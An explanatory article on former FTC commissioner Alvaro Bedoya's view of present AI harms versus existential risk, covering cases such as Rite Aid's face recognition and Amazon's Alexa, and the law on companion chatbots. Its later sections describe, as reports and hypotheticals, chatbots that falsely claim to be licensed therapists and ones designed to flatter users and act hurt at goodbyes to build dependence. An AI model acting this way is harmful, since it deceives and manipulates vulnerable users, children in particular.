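# Alvaro Bedoya on Present AI Harms and the AI Risk Debate

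## Bedoya's position in the AI risk debate of 2023

Alvaro Bedoya is an American privacy lawyer who served from 2022 to 2025 as a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. In the debate over AI risk, he is known mainly for a speech he gave to a conference of privacy professionals in April 2023, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model. He said he did not see the existential threats from AI that others saw. He argued that existing laws already applied to AI companies and that regulators should enforce them.

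The remark bears on the distinction between present harms and speculative risks, which runs through the whole debate. Present harms are injuries that AI systems already in use do to people, such as false accusations, fraud, discrimination and manipulation. Speculative risks are harms that have not yet occurred but that people predict from future or more capable systems. The gravest of these is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Bedoya's remark seems to put present harms first, but the rest of the speech makes his position harder to classify, because he also thought the new models posed a problem his agency had never faced before.

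### A privacy lawyer at the FTC

Bedoya came to AI through work on surveillance. Born in Peru, he became the first chief counsel of the US Senate's privacy subcommittee, which he had helped Senator Al Franken establish. He then founded the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. The center studied face surveillance and the surveillance of religious and ethnic minorities, according to *Alvaro Bedoya*, a biography published by the American Economic Liberties Project, the advocacy group he now advises. The digital-rights group EFF notes that he co-wrote a 2016 report on police use of face recognition. In *How I Became a Populist*, an essay about his time in office, Bedoya recalls that his Georgetown team also worked out how US immigration officers mine gas, water and electricity bills to find people to deport. His years of work on systems as simple as a pooled database of utility bills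 gave him good reason to think a machine could do serious damage without being very intelligent.

No Republican senator voted to confirm Bedoya, and Vice President Kamala Harris had to break ties in his favour three times. According to the FTC, he took office on 16 May 2022.

The five-seat commission he joined administers more than 80 statutes, writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. In his *Testimony of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2025), he said its original purpose was "to fight fraudsters and monopolists". Its most important power over AI comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid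 and that its benefits do not outweigh.

The unfairness test goes back to a policy statement that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980, which drew a similar line between present and speculative risk. The commissioners wrote that they were not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". They added in a footnote that an injury can count as substantial if it does a small harm to many people, or if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". A commissioner can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but only on a risk concrete enough to prove to a judge. It would be hard to meet that standard with a forecast that some future system might escape human control. Anyone in Bedoya's job would therefore have had reason to work on present harms, whatever they privately thought about more speculative risks.

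President Trump fired Bedoya and the other Democratic commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of the causes for removal listed in the FTC's statute. Bedoya sued, then resigned on 9 June because he could no longer go without an income, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bedoya Resigns From FTC, Seeks to Remain in Lawsuit* (2025). The trial court dismissed his claims as moot. Slaughter continued her case and lost when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026) that Congress could not shield FTC commissioners from dismissal at will.

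### The debate he stepped into

In the spring of 2023, two groups disagreed about which dangers of AI deserved attention. The existential-risk camp, meaning researchers and organisations that treat preventing an AI catastrophe as a leading priority, thought the laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody knew how to control. The AI ethics camp gave priority to discrimination, surveillance, labour and concentrated corporate power, and many of its members thought that talk of catastrophe distracted from what companies were already doing. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and ethics researchers replied within days. In late May, several hundred scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk.

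On 30 March, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to halt the commercial deployment of GPT-4 and to investigate OpenAI under Section 5, according to O'Melveny's *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023). The group called the model "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety", as MediaPost reported in *FTC Commissioner Challenges 'Myth' That Artificial Intelligence Is Unregulated*. Its demand was close to that of the pause letter but rested on ordinary consumer protection law. MediaPost attributed no view of the complaint to Bedoya.

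### The keynote of 5 April 2023

Bedoya spoke for 21 minutes at the International Association of Privacy Professionals' Global Privacy Summit in Washington. Fox News quoted the sentence that people remember, "I do not see the existential threats to our society that others do." He presented it as a personal view and offered it "with respect".

The press accounts of Bedoya's remark include no argument for it, no estimate of probability and no reply to any particular case for existential risk. It is also unclear how broadly he meant it. Notes on the summit by the law firm Perkins Coie (2023) record him as seeing no existential threats "from generative AI", meaning models that produce text, images or other content on request. That claim is narrower than one about AI in general. A person could agree that the chatbots of 2023 would not end civilisation and still worry a great deal about their successors,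 which was roughly the position of the people asking for a pause. A threat to "our society" also need not mean extinction. The remark is decent evidence of Bedoya's view of the AI of 2023, but rather weak evidence of his view of the long-run argument.

The trade press led with a different claim. "There is a very powerful myth out there that AI is unregulated," MediaPost quoted him as saying. He granted the myth its appeal, since it seems natural to ask how "dusty old laws" could apply to mysterious new technologies. His answer was that legislators had written those laws about conduct and injury, with no exemption for any particular tool: "There is no AI carve out." If a company makes a deceptive claim about AI, or by means of it, Section 5 applies. If a company injures people with AI in a way that meets the unfairness test, Section 5 applies again. Perkins Coie listed the other laws he named:

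- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers discrimination at work
- the Fair Housing Act
- the Equal Credit Opportunity Act
- tort and common law, under which injured people can sue for themselves

According to MediaPost, Bedoya said that the myth that AI is unregulated benefits only a "small subset of companies that are uninterested in compliance". Duball (2023), in the host organisation's report, *IAPP GPS 2023*, attached the same phrase to a different point, that noncompliance in generative AI was so far confined to a few firms. MediaPost's version is probably right, because it fits what he said next. He compared talk of unregulated AI to an older line, "We're not a taxi company, we're a tech company," which he said usually came just before a claim that local rules could not possibly apply.

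Bedoya's argument that AI is already regulated has held up well, and some critics of the FTC at the time accepted it. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group critical of the agency, cited Bedoya at an open FTC meeting in May 2023 when he too called it a myth that AI was unregulated. Jung was opposing a proposal from several senators for a new AI regulator, though, which shows that the point can serve people who want fewer new laws as well as people who want more enforcement.

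A law can apply to AI and still be insufficient. Two of Bedoya's colleagues made a similar point about data privacy two weeks later, at a U.S. House hearing. Slaughter testified that the unfairness test "allows us to reach some problematic data practices, but not all of them", and that the agency could not fix this by writing rules, since its rules can only cover conduct the FTC Act already prohibits. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, added that a Supreme Court decision had taken away one of the agency's main ways of getting money back for consumers. Neither was talking about AI specifically, but the same limits apply to AI because it falls under the same statute, Section 5. Bedoya's claim answers the objection that no rules exist, but it does much less to answer the objections that the rules are too weak or that a remedy after the fact is the wrong way to deal with a catastrophe.

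### Unpredictable products

Bedoya set existential threats aside, but he was troubled that the new models acquired abilities their makers had not planned. Fox News reported two of his examples. Language models had learned to play chess, and experts could not say exactly how. An early model had translated from English to French reasonably well although its training included little material for the task. (Fox called it the second iteration of ChatGPT, but Bedoya most likely meant GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, well before ChatGPT existed.) Some developers had called this tendency to gain unplanned abilities "a little bit scary". Bedoya said that the developers' statements, combined with the models' unpredictability and inexplicability, amounted to something that consumer protection authorities had "never reckoned with".

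He explained this with the iPhone. When Apple launched it, the company knew it was a phone, a camera, a web browser, an email client and a calendar. Bedoya asked his audience to imagine Apple releasing it to 100 million people without knowing what it could do or why, "all while claiming to be frightened of it".

Bedoya was making two complaints with this comparison: that a company is selling something whose functions it cannot list, and that it is doing so while saying it is afraid of the product. Someone worried about existential risk would recognise both complaints, and would differ from Bedoya mostly about how bad the unlisted functions might be. He drew a legal conclusion from them: the fact that nobody can explain or predict a product "is rarely a legally cognizable defense". He said the FTC had often sued companies for failing to take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable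 risks". Duball reported him adding that the commission had historically not responded well to companies that disclaimed responsibility because their product was an unintelligible black box. He repeated the point at the House hearing on 18 April, saying, according to Fox News, "It's not okay to say that your algorithm is a black box."

A company can foresee a kind of harm, such as a chatbot sometimes inventing accusations about real people, without foreseeing any given instance. This seems to weaken the defense that nobody can predict what a model will do, so the resulting harm was not reasonably foreseeable and falls outside the rule Bedoya had just stated. His wording does leave a little room for that defense, since he said "rarely" rather than "never". But a developer who has publicly called the product frightening will struggle to argue later that nobody expected trouble. On this reading,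 the fears that Bedoya did not share were still useful to him as evidence of what the companies knew.

For some uses, being unable to explain a model is a legal problem whether or not its harms were foreseeable. Bedoya told companies that use AI for "important eligibility decisions" that their ability to explain the product might be critical to complying with the law. Credit is the clearest case, because US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender who doesn't know why the model rejected someone cannot do this.

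OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. "This is a mistake," Bedoya said. He said outside researchers and government officials needed to help stress-test such models, and he did not see how they could do so with so little information. He also warned companies about products that lead people to think they are dealing with a real person.

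### Two fronts in 2024

Ten months later, Bedoya set out his priorities again in *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024), a public interview on 12 February at State of the Net, a technology policy conference. Cristiano Lima-Strong of *The Washington Post* asked him for the most pressing issue that AI posed for the agency, and Bedoya gave two.

The first was to keep up with generative AI. The FTC had opened a 6(b) study, an inquiry that compels companies to hand over information without accusing them of breaking the law. It covered the investments and partnerships of companies including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Hendrix (2024), in *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future*. Bedoya wanted to know who controlled scarce inputs, such as computing power and skilled staff, and how that affected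 new entrants. The agency had also met with artists and writers whose livelihoods were at stake. It had made clear, in a settlement over Amazon's Alexa, that needing data to train a model is no excuse for breaking privacy law.

Bedoya said he felt "very strongly" about the second front. While everyone watched the advanced models, he said, "simpler, but no less consequential, systems" were spreading through decisions about who gets hired or fired, what rent people pay, and what health care they receive. He thought the FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition had received too little attention. Global Data Review once wrote that he kept his focus on the more common decision-making tools while ChatGPT took over public discussion. That describes his emphasis fairly, but in 2024 he said both fronts were "front of mind" and named generative AI first.

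Bedoya made his clearest statement about proof in the same interview, in an answer about social media and teenagers. To bring a case, he said, the FTC must show that a technology caused harm. But for best practices, which nobody enforces in court, he preferred to ask, "Can you prove it is safe?" That question puts the burden of proof on the company, which is close to what many people worried about existential risk want from AI laboratories. Bedoya did not extend the idea to those laboratories, and he was discussing children's use of social media, where there was already research to debate. Still, he evidently did not think regulators should ignore a danger until someone had proved it.

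Bedoya came closest to weighing the two kinds of risk against each other in September 2024, in *Fifty Questions*, a speech made up almost entirely of questions. He observed that some people fear rogue AIs will attack the power grid or the water supply, and asked whether algorithms that set household utility bills, rents and wages should trouble us more (Bedoya, 2024). He left the question open, though his answer is not hard to guess. Asking which risk should worry us more is milder than saying, as he had in 2023, that he did not see the threat.

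## Surveillance, discrimination and fraud: the harms he pursued

In February 2024 Bedoya told the State of the Net audience that he wanted to underline the Rite Aid settlement "like 16 times". The pharmacy chain had spent eight years scanning customers' faces to catch shoplifters. Its system was crude compared with the language models that had worried him in 2023, but it harmed people in ways the FTC could document.

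### What Rite Aid's cameras did

The details are allegations from a complaint that the FTC (2023) filed in federal court on 19 December, together with a proposed settlement. Rite Aid settled before a court could test the allegations, as Bedoya acknowledged when he described the case. All three sitting commissioners voted to bring the case, though both Republican seats were empty.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 without telling customers. The system used a watchlist of people the company suspected of crimes in its stores or the police were looking for. Employees took stills from security footage, photographed people with their phones and sometimes photographed a driver's licence. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and the company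 generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

Cameras photographed everyone who came in, and software compared each face with the list. The software gave each comparison a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it was that the two images showed the same person. If the score was above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the system sent an alert to an employee's phone. The alert contained both pictures and an instruction but usually not the score, so the employee couldn't tell a strong match from a marginal one. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

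Some of the false matches probably resulted from the number of comparisons. When hundreds of stores check every visitor against tens of thousands of pictures, even a tiny error rate will flag a lot of innocent people. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system produced over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the list. In one five-day period, a single picture set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores. Another picture, uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly all of them around Los Angeles. The FTC said these made up almost 5% of all alerts in the period, which implies a total of more than 20,000 in about ten weeks.

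Bad photographs made things worse. One vendor had warned that an entry without a good picture "is not useful". Rite Aid's own rules called for even lighting and a neutral expression, but staff regularly ignored them. One employee told the vendor that most camera images were inadequate, partly because many thefts happened at night.

Rite Aid could have found this out with little effort. It never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the product, even though the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It didn't measure false alerts during the pilot, and when it changed vendors it again asked for no test results. The later system let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", but they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. This is presumably why the FTC could allege thousands of false matches but couldn't give an overall error rate.

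Employees acting on a false match stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distraught. Employees at another store called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they later described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Other people had to leave without their medicine.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's use of face recognition was especially likely to hurt Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. That count is hard to dispute. Alerts were also more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when they were for people with typically feminine names. This evidence is less direct, since a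 low score makes an error more likely without showing that one occurred, and Rite Aid never measured its errors by race or sex. Outside research points the same way. Bedoya (2023), in *Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, had cited some of it seven months earlier, along with the case of a Detroit teenager whom a skating rink turned away because its system had misidentified her with 97% confidence.

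### How the facts meet the unfairness test

The FTC charged Rite Aid with using face recognition without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm that false matches were likely to cause. Each part of the unfairness test applies to that failure. The FTC did not claim that face recognition is unfair in itself.

Humiliation alone might not have counted as substantial injury, because the FTC's 1980 policy statement said that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But the FTC could also point to searches, calls to the police, and customers whom staff turned away without their prescriptions. Because the unfairness test also covers likely injuries, the FTC could count the risk of wrongful arrest without finding anyone the police had wrongly arrested.

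Shoppers cannot reasonably avoid harm from a system they don't know about, and Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal its system to customers or the media. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2024) argued more generally that algorithmic unfairness is unavoidable because it hurts people "invisibly, at scale, and because of who they are". The case against Rite Aid on this point depends mostly on secrecy, so a competitor that disclosed its system with a sign on the door would have a better defence, though still a weak one where there is no other pharmacy nearby. In the same testimony, Bedoya cited a study of the 30 largest US cities which found that Black and Latino neighbourhoods were less likely to have a pharmacy.

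*Not outweighed by benefits.* The complaint merely asserts, in a single sentence, that the harms outweigh any benefits. Shoplifting costs stores money, and the FTC gave no estimate of how much of it the cameras prevented. This would be the weakest part of the case if the FTC had objected to face recognition itself. But the FTC objected to the missing precautions, so it arguably only had to show that the harm exceeded what Rite Aid saved by not testing the system or training its staff properly, which looks easy to show.

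### Rite Aid as a model for other algorithms

Under the settlement, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had built from them, and direct third parties to do the same. If it ever used another automated biometric system for those purposes, it would have to:

- test it before deployment and every year afterwards, including for bias
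- shut it down if inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm
- post clear notices, and write to anyone it put on a list or took action against
- investigate complaints and answer them in writing

The bias tests had to cover combinations of traits. "That's where bias lives," Bedoya told Hendrix. A system can do reasonably well on women as a group and on Black people as a group and still fail badly on Black women.

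He called the settlement a "strong baseline" for future cases against unfair algorithms, and said it was the first in which the Commission had applied the unfairness test to an algorithm. He went further in his personal view that Section 5 required any company that automates important decisions about people's lives to take reasonable measures to identify and prevent foreseeable harms. His examples were a résumé screener that learned from a mostly male workforce to reject women, an advertising platform that steered housing ads away from people by sex and estimated race, and a lender whose model charged more to borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges.

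The model fits some of these better than others. Rite Aid's customers knew they had been thrown out, but a rejected job applicant usually never learns that an algorithm was involved. That makes notice and a right to contest more valuable in hiring than in a pharmacy, but it also makes violations harder to find. The unfairness test also covers injury to consumers, and a job applicant may not count as a consumer of the employer, so civil rights law seems a better fit for hiring.

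A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Bedoya admitted to Hendrix that the FTC could not pursue every case, and he hoped that other companies would read the order and change their practices on their own. The FTC's complaint sought an injunction but no compensation for the people Rite Aid had wrongly accused, so the deterrent was mostly the ban and the bad publicity. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the testing regime the FTC wrote for the company was never tried there.

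### Children's voices and personal prices

The case against Amazon in May 2023 concerned an earlier stage of AI, the collection of data to train it. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, saves each request as a sound file and a written transcript. More than 800,000 children used it through their own profiles, according to FTC staff. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, and that when parents asked it to delete them, it deleted the audio but kept transcripts. Bedoya later told Congress that one reason Amazon gave for keeping the data was that it helped refine the voice recognition algorithm. FTC staff thought children's recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults.

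Under a Children's Online Privacy Protection Act rule, companies may keep a child's data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose for which they collected it, and must delete it when a parent asks. The government had to show only that Amazon had broken this rule, not that any child had suffered as a result. It also charged Amazon with deception, because the company had told users they could delete their recordings, and with unfairness over its privacy practices.

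Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to delete child profiles that had been inactive for 18 months unless a parent wanted to keep them, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The payment is less than half an hour's revenue at Amazon's 2022 sales. The agreement also bars Amazon from using data to create or improve a product after a customer has told it to delete that data. This is probably the more important term, because a company that wants the recordings for training gains little by keeping them if it cannot train on them.

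Sellers can also use personal data, such as location or browsing history, to estimate what each person will pay and set an individual price, a practice called surveillance pricing. In July 2024, while Bedoya was a commissioner, the FTC opened a 6(b) study of eight companies that offered tools or advice for doing this. FTC staff published early findings in January 2025, days before the change of administration. The two Republican commissioners objected to the release, saying the work was unfinished.

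The unfairness test is harder to apply here than in Rite Aid. Paying more is an injury, and shoppers can't easily avoid a personalized price when they don't know it is personalized. But some customers pay less under the same system, so the FTC would have to show that the losses outweigh those gains. The FTC had no rule against the practice at the start of 2026. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the agency was asking Instacart, a grocery delivery company, about a tool that showed different shoppers different prices. Instacart said its tests were random and did not use personal data, so that inquiry may not settle the legal question.

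### Voice cloning, false AI claims and Rytr

Section 5 applies to AI most easily in cases of fraud. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a person to generate any speech in that person's voice. FTC staff have described scammers using it to pose as a relative or a company executive who needs money. This is deception whatever tool the scammer uses. Finding the scammer is harder, especially when they are abroad. The FTC conceded in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, that civil suits do not always deter people who are willing to commit crimes, and that international cases are difficult and expensive.

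One answer is to hold the suppliers of the tools liable. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies to cover individuals too. It also asked whether it should be unlawful for a firm, such as an AI platform, to provide a service that it knows or has reason to know is being used for harmful impersonation. Bedoya and Slaughter joined a statement by Khan explaining the proposal, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Proposes Rule to Make Impersonating Government Entities and Businesses Unlawful* (2024). The FTC also ran a competition for defences against cloned voices and concluded that there was no single solution. One of the four winning entries checks calls in two-second chunks.

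It is hard to say how much of the problem cloning accounts for. The FTC says Americans reported over $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025, but that total covers all impersonation, with or without AI.

Bedoya did not want to suppress the technology, but consent mattered a good deal to him. He told Hendrix that he found reviving dead people's voices a little creepy, yet he praised a documentary that recreated Andy Warhol's voice with the permission of those who manage his legacy.

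In other frauds, the company misdescribes the AI itself. In September 2024 the FTC announced several cases about false AI claims. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", which the FTC said could not substitute for a human lawyer. Another business allegedly took at least $25 million by promising people that AI-powered tools would earn them thousands of dollars a month from online shops. The FTC can bring such cases without understanding how a model works. It compares the claim with what the product does and asks whether the difference would matter to a buyer. Bedoya described these cases as "more traditional" fraud in a footnote to his April 2025 testimony.

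They have also fared best since the change of administration. In 2025 the FTC sued Air AI over its promises of business growth and earnings. It also finalised orders against Workado, which had overstated the accuracy of its detector of AI-written text, and accessiBe, which had to pay $1 million.

The September 2024 case that was later set aside was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for writing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature produced reviews with specific details that the user had not supplied and that would almost certainly be false. It also alleged that some subscribers had generated very large numbers of reviews. The proposed order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. Bedoya was in the 3-2 majority.

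Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republicans, dissented. They argued that a writing tool has honest uses, such as helping a real customer draft a real review, and that the FTC should not treat a general-purpose tool as illegal because someone might use it to deceive. I think this objection has force, since the case rested on what people could do with the reviews rather than on shoppers a review had misled. The majority's best reply is that a feature which invents details about a product is much closer to fraud than a blank page. Still, of the cases discussed here, this one came closest to punishing a speculative harm. The February 2024 proposal on impersonation was more cautious, because it would have covered only suppliers who knew, or had reason to know, of actual misuse.

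The Commission made the Rytr order final in December 2024. A year later, with Ferguson as chair, it set the order aside. It found that the original complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, which the Trump administration's AI policy aimed to promote.

### Workers and their replacements

In November 2023, Bedoya said he was particularly focused on what AI meant for labour, according to Communications Daily's *Bedoya*. In April 2025, two weeks after Trump fired him, he told a House subcommittee that competition between AI and workers was "the most important challenge we face today".

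Some of what Bedoya described was already happening. In call centres, software tells even experienced operators what to say and when, and he reported that five surveillance technologies track the average American call-centre worker. Film companies had told background actors to submit to full-body scans, often with no extra pay and almost no information about how the companies would use the data. Bedoya contrasted this with the martial artist Jet Li, who had turned down a role in a *Matrix* sequel two decades earlier because the producers wanted to record and own his movements. Li knew what the producers wanted and could refuse, whereas Jasiri Booker, who performed movements for a *Spider-Man* video game, did not know what would happen to his data.

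Bedoya said that technology already replaces and regulates workers, and predicted that "in the not too distant future, it will replicate them". He asked how people could compete with a digital version of themselves that works around the clock, and whether it was fair to make them train it.

His evidence for this was more mixed than the evidence about monitoring. He said that developers had trained call-centre algorithms on "thousands of hours of audio" from current workers' calls. One source in his footnote is about emotion-detection software, which is used to supervise workers rather than replace them. But another describes a call centre that recorded all its calls to train chatbots, and a CVS executive had said that the company wanted AI to answer more of its customers' questions. The prediction therefore had some basis, but Bedoya was asking Congress for immediate "strong, bright line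 protections" against a harm that had mostly not happened yet.

Existing consumer law would not easily provide them. The unfairness test has the same difficulty with workers as with job applicants, and an employer can argue that anyone who agreed to a scan could have refused it. Bedoya had in mind a separate clause of Section 5, which bans unfair methods of competition. He told Hendrix that Congress had designed it to let the FTC stop such methods "in their incipiency", before the harm sets in. He thought the clause would be important for AI-related labour claims in the entertainment industry.

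In April 2025, though, he did not rely on it. He told the subcommittee that workers could get protection in two ways. One was collective bargaining, through which the Screen Actors Guild had won a requirement that studios inform actors, get their agreement and pay them before making digital replicas. The other was a new workplace privacy law covering the data employers collect and the algorithms they use to manage people. In the same testimony he repeated that AI is not unregulated, but he was asking for new rules on the problem he now considered most important.

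## Chatbots that seem human or sentient

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. When Bedoya gave his keynote seven weeks later, people were still arguing about whether such systems might be sentient. Duball reported that he complained of "breathless pieces" in the press and the "very dry response" they drew from technical experts. The experts said the systems have no emotions and only imitate human speech, according to Fox News's summary. "I worry that this debate obscures the point," Bedoya said. He argued that the legal question is how "regular people see it, understand it and feel it".

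*GPS 2023* (Moens and Selby, 2023), an account by two attendees, lists among Bedoya's personal views that the models' outputs mimic human thought and are not actual intelligence. His legal argument does not depend on this view. A company that lets customers believe a chatbot is a human friend is misleading them even if the chatbot has experiences. If it has none, the company can't defend itself by saying that every computer scientist knows this when its customers don't.

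Whether a chatbot has feelings could matter if the company itself says it does, because a true claim isn't deceptive. In practice it would make little difference, because the FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, and no company has good evidence that its chatbot feels anything. FTC staff were blunter than Bedoya about this. In *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a 2024 post on the agency's business blog, Atleson noted that some companies talk about their products having feelings and added "(they don't)".

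Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale from 1 to 100. Two thirds gave it more than the minimum, and people who used it more tended to rate it higher. The results suggest that the idea that ChatGPT has feelings isn't confined to a gullible few, but they don't show that most Americans believe it, because a score just above the minimum may only mean "I can't rule it out".

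### A chatbot that claims a licence

The FTC (1983) set out its deception test in a letter to Congress. The agency must show that something is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

The FTC can find a practice deceptive without showing that anyone was misled, and it judges the overall impression rather than each phrase alone. But companies don't have to answer for every misunderstanding. For example, a baker can sell Danish pastry even though a few people may think it all comes from Denmark.

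If a practice targets or mainly affects a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. The FTC has explained elsewhere that an interpretation that is unreasonable for an adult may well be reasonable for a child.

Suppose a 14-year-old boy tells a companion chatbot, one built to act as a friend or partner, that he feels hopeless. It replies that it is a licensed therapist and that he can tell it anything. Small print below the chat says that all characters are fictional.

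The statement is false, but the company will probably argue that it didn't make the statement, because the model produced the sentence and another user may have written the character. This is the company's best defence, and the 1983 letter doesn't settle whether it works, because the letter's examples all involve human sellers. The FTC could reply that the company built the system, hosts the character and profits from the conversation, so offering the service is itself a practice likely to mislead. That reply would be much stronger if the company already knew that its characters claimed to have licences.

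An adult might laugh at the claim, but a distressed 14-year-old has less reason to doubt it. If the company says it intended the app for adults, evidence of how many teenagers use it should count for more than its terms of service. The small print probably won't help much either, since the FTC warns that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. The company would have a better case if the boy had asked the chatbot to play a therapist, because he would have set up the fiction himself.

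Materiality is easy to show here because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health are material. A boy who thinks he already has a therapist may keep using the app and never tell a parent how he feels. In a deception case, the FTC treats a material falsehood as likely to injure, so it wouldn't have to prove that the conversation made him worse.

A similar dispute reached court in May 2026, when Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a service on which people create and talk to chatbot characters. One character, "Emilie", had the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient," according to Michigan Public (2026). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* adds that a chatbot claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number. The state sued under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids people and companies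 from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals without a licence. Because it didn't use deception law, it should not have to argue about what a reasonable teenager would believe, though Character.AI can still argue that the character made the claim. The suit fits Bedoya's view that older laws already cover AI, though it doesn't rely on Section 5.

### Dependence without a false statement

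Now suppose the chatbot claims no licence and reminds the boy on every screen that it is a machine. The company has designed it to remember what he says, flatter him and sound hurt when he leaves. After three months he talks to it for five hours a day and has stopped seeing his friends. He believes nothing false, so the FTC would have to rely on unfairness.

That case is harder to make at every step. Loneliness and lost sleep may not count as substantial injury, given the FTC's reluctance to rely on emotional harm alone, although self-harm would. The company will say he could have avoided the injury by closing the app. The FTC would answer that he is a child and that the design makes it harder for him to stop. In *The Luring Test*, published the month after Bedoya's speech, Atleson said manipulation can be unlawful when people act "contrary to their intended goals". That description fits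 someone who wants to cancel a subscription better than it fits a boy who wants to keep talking.

The company will also point to benefits, since some lonely people find comfort in a chatbot. The FTC could avoid weighing the whole product by objecting to one feature, much as it objected to Rite Aid's missing precautions rather than to face recognition in general. The hurt goodbye would be a good target because it is hard to see what the boy gains from it.

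Staff guidance has focused on cases where attachment to a chatbot costs people money. In 2024 Atleson told companies not to use that attachment to sell more services, and said a chatbot shouldn't plead with a customer who tries to cancel. He also called offering bots that perform as if human "a deliberate design choice". This makes it harder for a company to treat the resulting attachment as an accident, but staff guidance isn't binding, and a court could disagree with it.

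The best-known experiment on dependence provides only some of the evidence the FTC would need. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In every group, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people.

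But the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The conditions the researchers assigned had smaller, mixed effects. Personal conversations, for instance, led to slightly more loneliness but somewhat less dependence than open-ended ones. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. It also included no children. The trial gives some reason to worry about heavy users, but it is weak evidence that any particular design caused a child's dependence.

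### The 6(b) study and Bedoya's warnings

The companies probably have better evidence. In September 2025 the FTC opened a 6(b) study of companion chatbots and sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

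Trump had fired Bedoya six months earlier, and the three commissioners who voted for the study were all Republicans, but their reasons were close to his. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025) treated the models' unpredictability as a reason for concern and saw "a threat of a wholly new order" in chatbots that condone sexual abuse or encourage people to hurt themselves. He also insisted that chatbots are "products like any other", subject to the consumer protection laws. Bedoya had made both points together in 2023.

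At an advertising conference in New York the same month, Bedoya saved his harshest criticism for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to AdExchanger's *Advertisers Probably Shouldn’t Target Teens At All, Cautions Former FTC Commissioner* (2025). He said people of all ages were spending hours on "what they see as meaningful relationships with for-profit algorithms". He called this "ripe for abuse" and objected to chatbots that present themselves as psychologists or therapists. In 2023, by contrast, he had ended his keynote by saying that automated decisions about parole, jobs, housing, loans and hospital care concerned him most, according to Moens and Selby.

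He proposed two warnings that would stay on the screen. One would direct anyone who had expressed suicidal thoughts to a prevention hotline. The other would remind younger users that "this is not an actual human being talking to you". This reminder would help against deception, but it would do less for the boy in the second example, who already knows the chatbot is not human.

Bedoya's advice to advertisers is more relevant to the problem of dependence. He told them to be "very cautious" about reaching teenagers through AI chatbots, and to think hard about funding companies that try to keep teenagers online for longer. If a chatbot company earns more when children stay longer, it has a reason to design a chatbot that acts hurt when they say goodbye. Advertisers can weaken that incentive without a new law, but they have no such influence over companies that rely on subscriptions, which have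 a similar incentive.

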